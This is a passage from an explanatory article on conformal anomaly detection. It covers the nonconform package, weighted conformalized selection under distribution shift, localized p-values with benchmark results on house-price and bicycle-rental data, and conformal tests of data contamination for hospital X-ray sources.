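Hennhöfer and colleagues provide these methods in their Python package, nonconform. The user chooses a detector, a way of getting reference scores and a way of computing p-values. The simplest way to get reference scores is to set aside part of the normal data as the reference set. In their example on the shuttle data, which used an isolation forest, 1,000 reference examples and a 20% limit on the false discovery rate, the program found 99% of anomalies, and 18% of its flags were wrong.

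Other methods use the same examples for both training and reference. They fit the detector several times and score each example with versions that did not train on it. With 250 normal examples, this gives 250 reference scores instead of the 125 from an even split, so the smallest possible p-value falls from 1/126 to 1/251. The guarantee is weaker because the reference scores no longer come from one fixed function.

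If the inputs have changed, the user adds a weight estimator, such as a logistic regression or a random forest. The program then replaces the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with weighted conformalized selection, a method by Jin and Candès. Benjamini–Hochberg relies on positive dependence, which can fail with weights because exchanging a test record with a reference example also changes the weights in the reference set. Weighted conformalized selection recomputes the other p-values for each record before deciding which records to flag.

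Hennhöfer and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial shift, selecting shuttle records so that the normal test data differed from the reference set along a single direction in the data. Weighting brought the average false discovery rate back within the 10% limit, both with the true ratio and with one estimated by logistic regression. According to the nonconform guide, ratio estimates become unreliable when inputs have many features or data are scarce, and bad weights can make results worse than no weights. The package also cannot combine weights with the adjustments that make p-values valid for the particular reference set drawn.

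The package blocks some detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, because the score they give an input can depend on the other inputs in the batch. This casts some doubt on the earlier WDBC results, since Hennhöfer and Preisach used COPOD in 11 of their 20 trials on that dataset.

### Comparing an input only with similar ones

Some inputs are unusual only in context. Three hundred bicycle rentals in an hour may be normal at 8 a.m. but very strange at 3 a.m. A localized p-value accounts for this by giving more weight to reference examples that resemble the new input, in this case those from a similar time of day.

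Using similarity directly as the weight does not give a valid p-value. Suppose three points A, B and C lie in a row, so that B neighbours both A and C, and B has the lowest score. One of the three, chosen at random, is the new input, and we compare it only with its neighbours. If it is A or C, it has the higher of two scores, so p = 1/2. If it is B, it has the lowest of three scores, so p = 1. The p-value is therefore at most 0.5 with probability 2/3, but for a valid p-value this probability can be no more than 1/2.

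*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two solutions. One draws a random point near the new input and measures how similar every example, including the new input, is to that point. The other computes a local p-value for every example in the pool, treats these p-values as new scores and ranks them as usual. In the three-point example, A and C tie for the smallest local p-value, so each gets a final p-value of 2/3 and the test is valid.

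Their own method takes the second approach. It also uses the other test inputs to estimate what is normal locally, with weights that reduce the influence of likely anomalies. Wu and colleagues compared it with ordinary p-values and the random-point method at a 20% limit on the false discovery rate. The residual score is the distance between the actual and predicted value, and the quantile score is the distance outside a predicted range. Each cell gives the false discovery rate, then the power:

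| Data and score | Ordinary | Random point | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, residual | 15.0%, 56.5% | 16.8%, 61.5% | 15.2%, 79.2% |
| House prices, quantile | 13.3%, 52.9% | 15.3%, 52.0% | 14.0%, 64.2% |
| Bicycle rentals, residual | 14.5%, 25.8% | 23.8%, 39.3% | 15.8%, 57.3% |
| Bicycle rentals, quantile | 14.9%, 38.3% | 20.9%, 38.8% | 16.5%, 50.2% |

The new method had the highest power in every row. The random-point method exceeded the limit on the bicycle data, which Wu and colleagues attribute to dependence over time. The house-price test gives local methods an advantage, because the team defined the anomalies as the 10% of houses with the highest scores within each of two neighbourhood groups. On the bicycle data, the quantile score raised the power of ordinary p-values from 25.8% to 38.3%, so a score that already accounts for context can provide part of the benefit.

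Localized p-values do not replace the density-ratio correction. The proof that the new method controls the false discovery rate assumes that the context has the same distribution in the reference set and among normal test inputs. In the bicycle example, both must have the same mix of hours. Wu and colleagues report that the method tolerated some changes in this mix, but the proof does not cover them.

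### Adding new reference data

An organisation can also replace old reference examples with recent ones, but unchecked recent data may contain anomalies. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a small sample from each outside source before acquiring the rest.

Suppose a hospital accepts up to 10% contamination and receives 100 X-rays from another hospital. At least 90 should be in-distribution on average, and about half of those should have p-values above 0.5 when ranked against the hospital's own clean reference set. If only 25 of the 100 p-values are above 0.5, instead of the expected 45 or more, the source is probably too contaminated. Vejling and colleagues turn this count into a p-value for the whole source that allows for the shared reference set. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure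 to the p-values of all the sources, which limits the expected share of acceptable sources among those the hospital rejects.

The test measures how similar an image is to the hospital's existing images. If the hospital has just bought a new X-ray machine, it may need images from other hospitals that use the same model, but the test could lead it to reject those images because they differ from its old ones.
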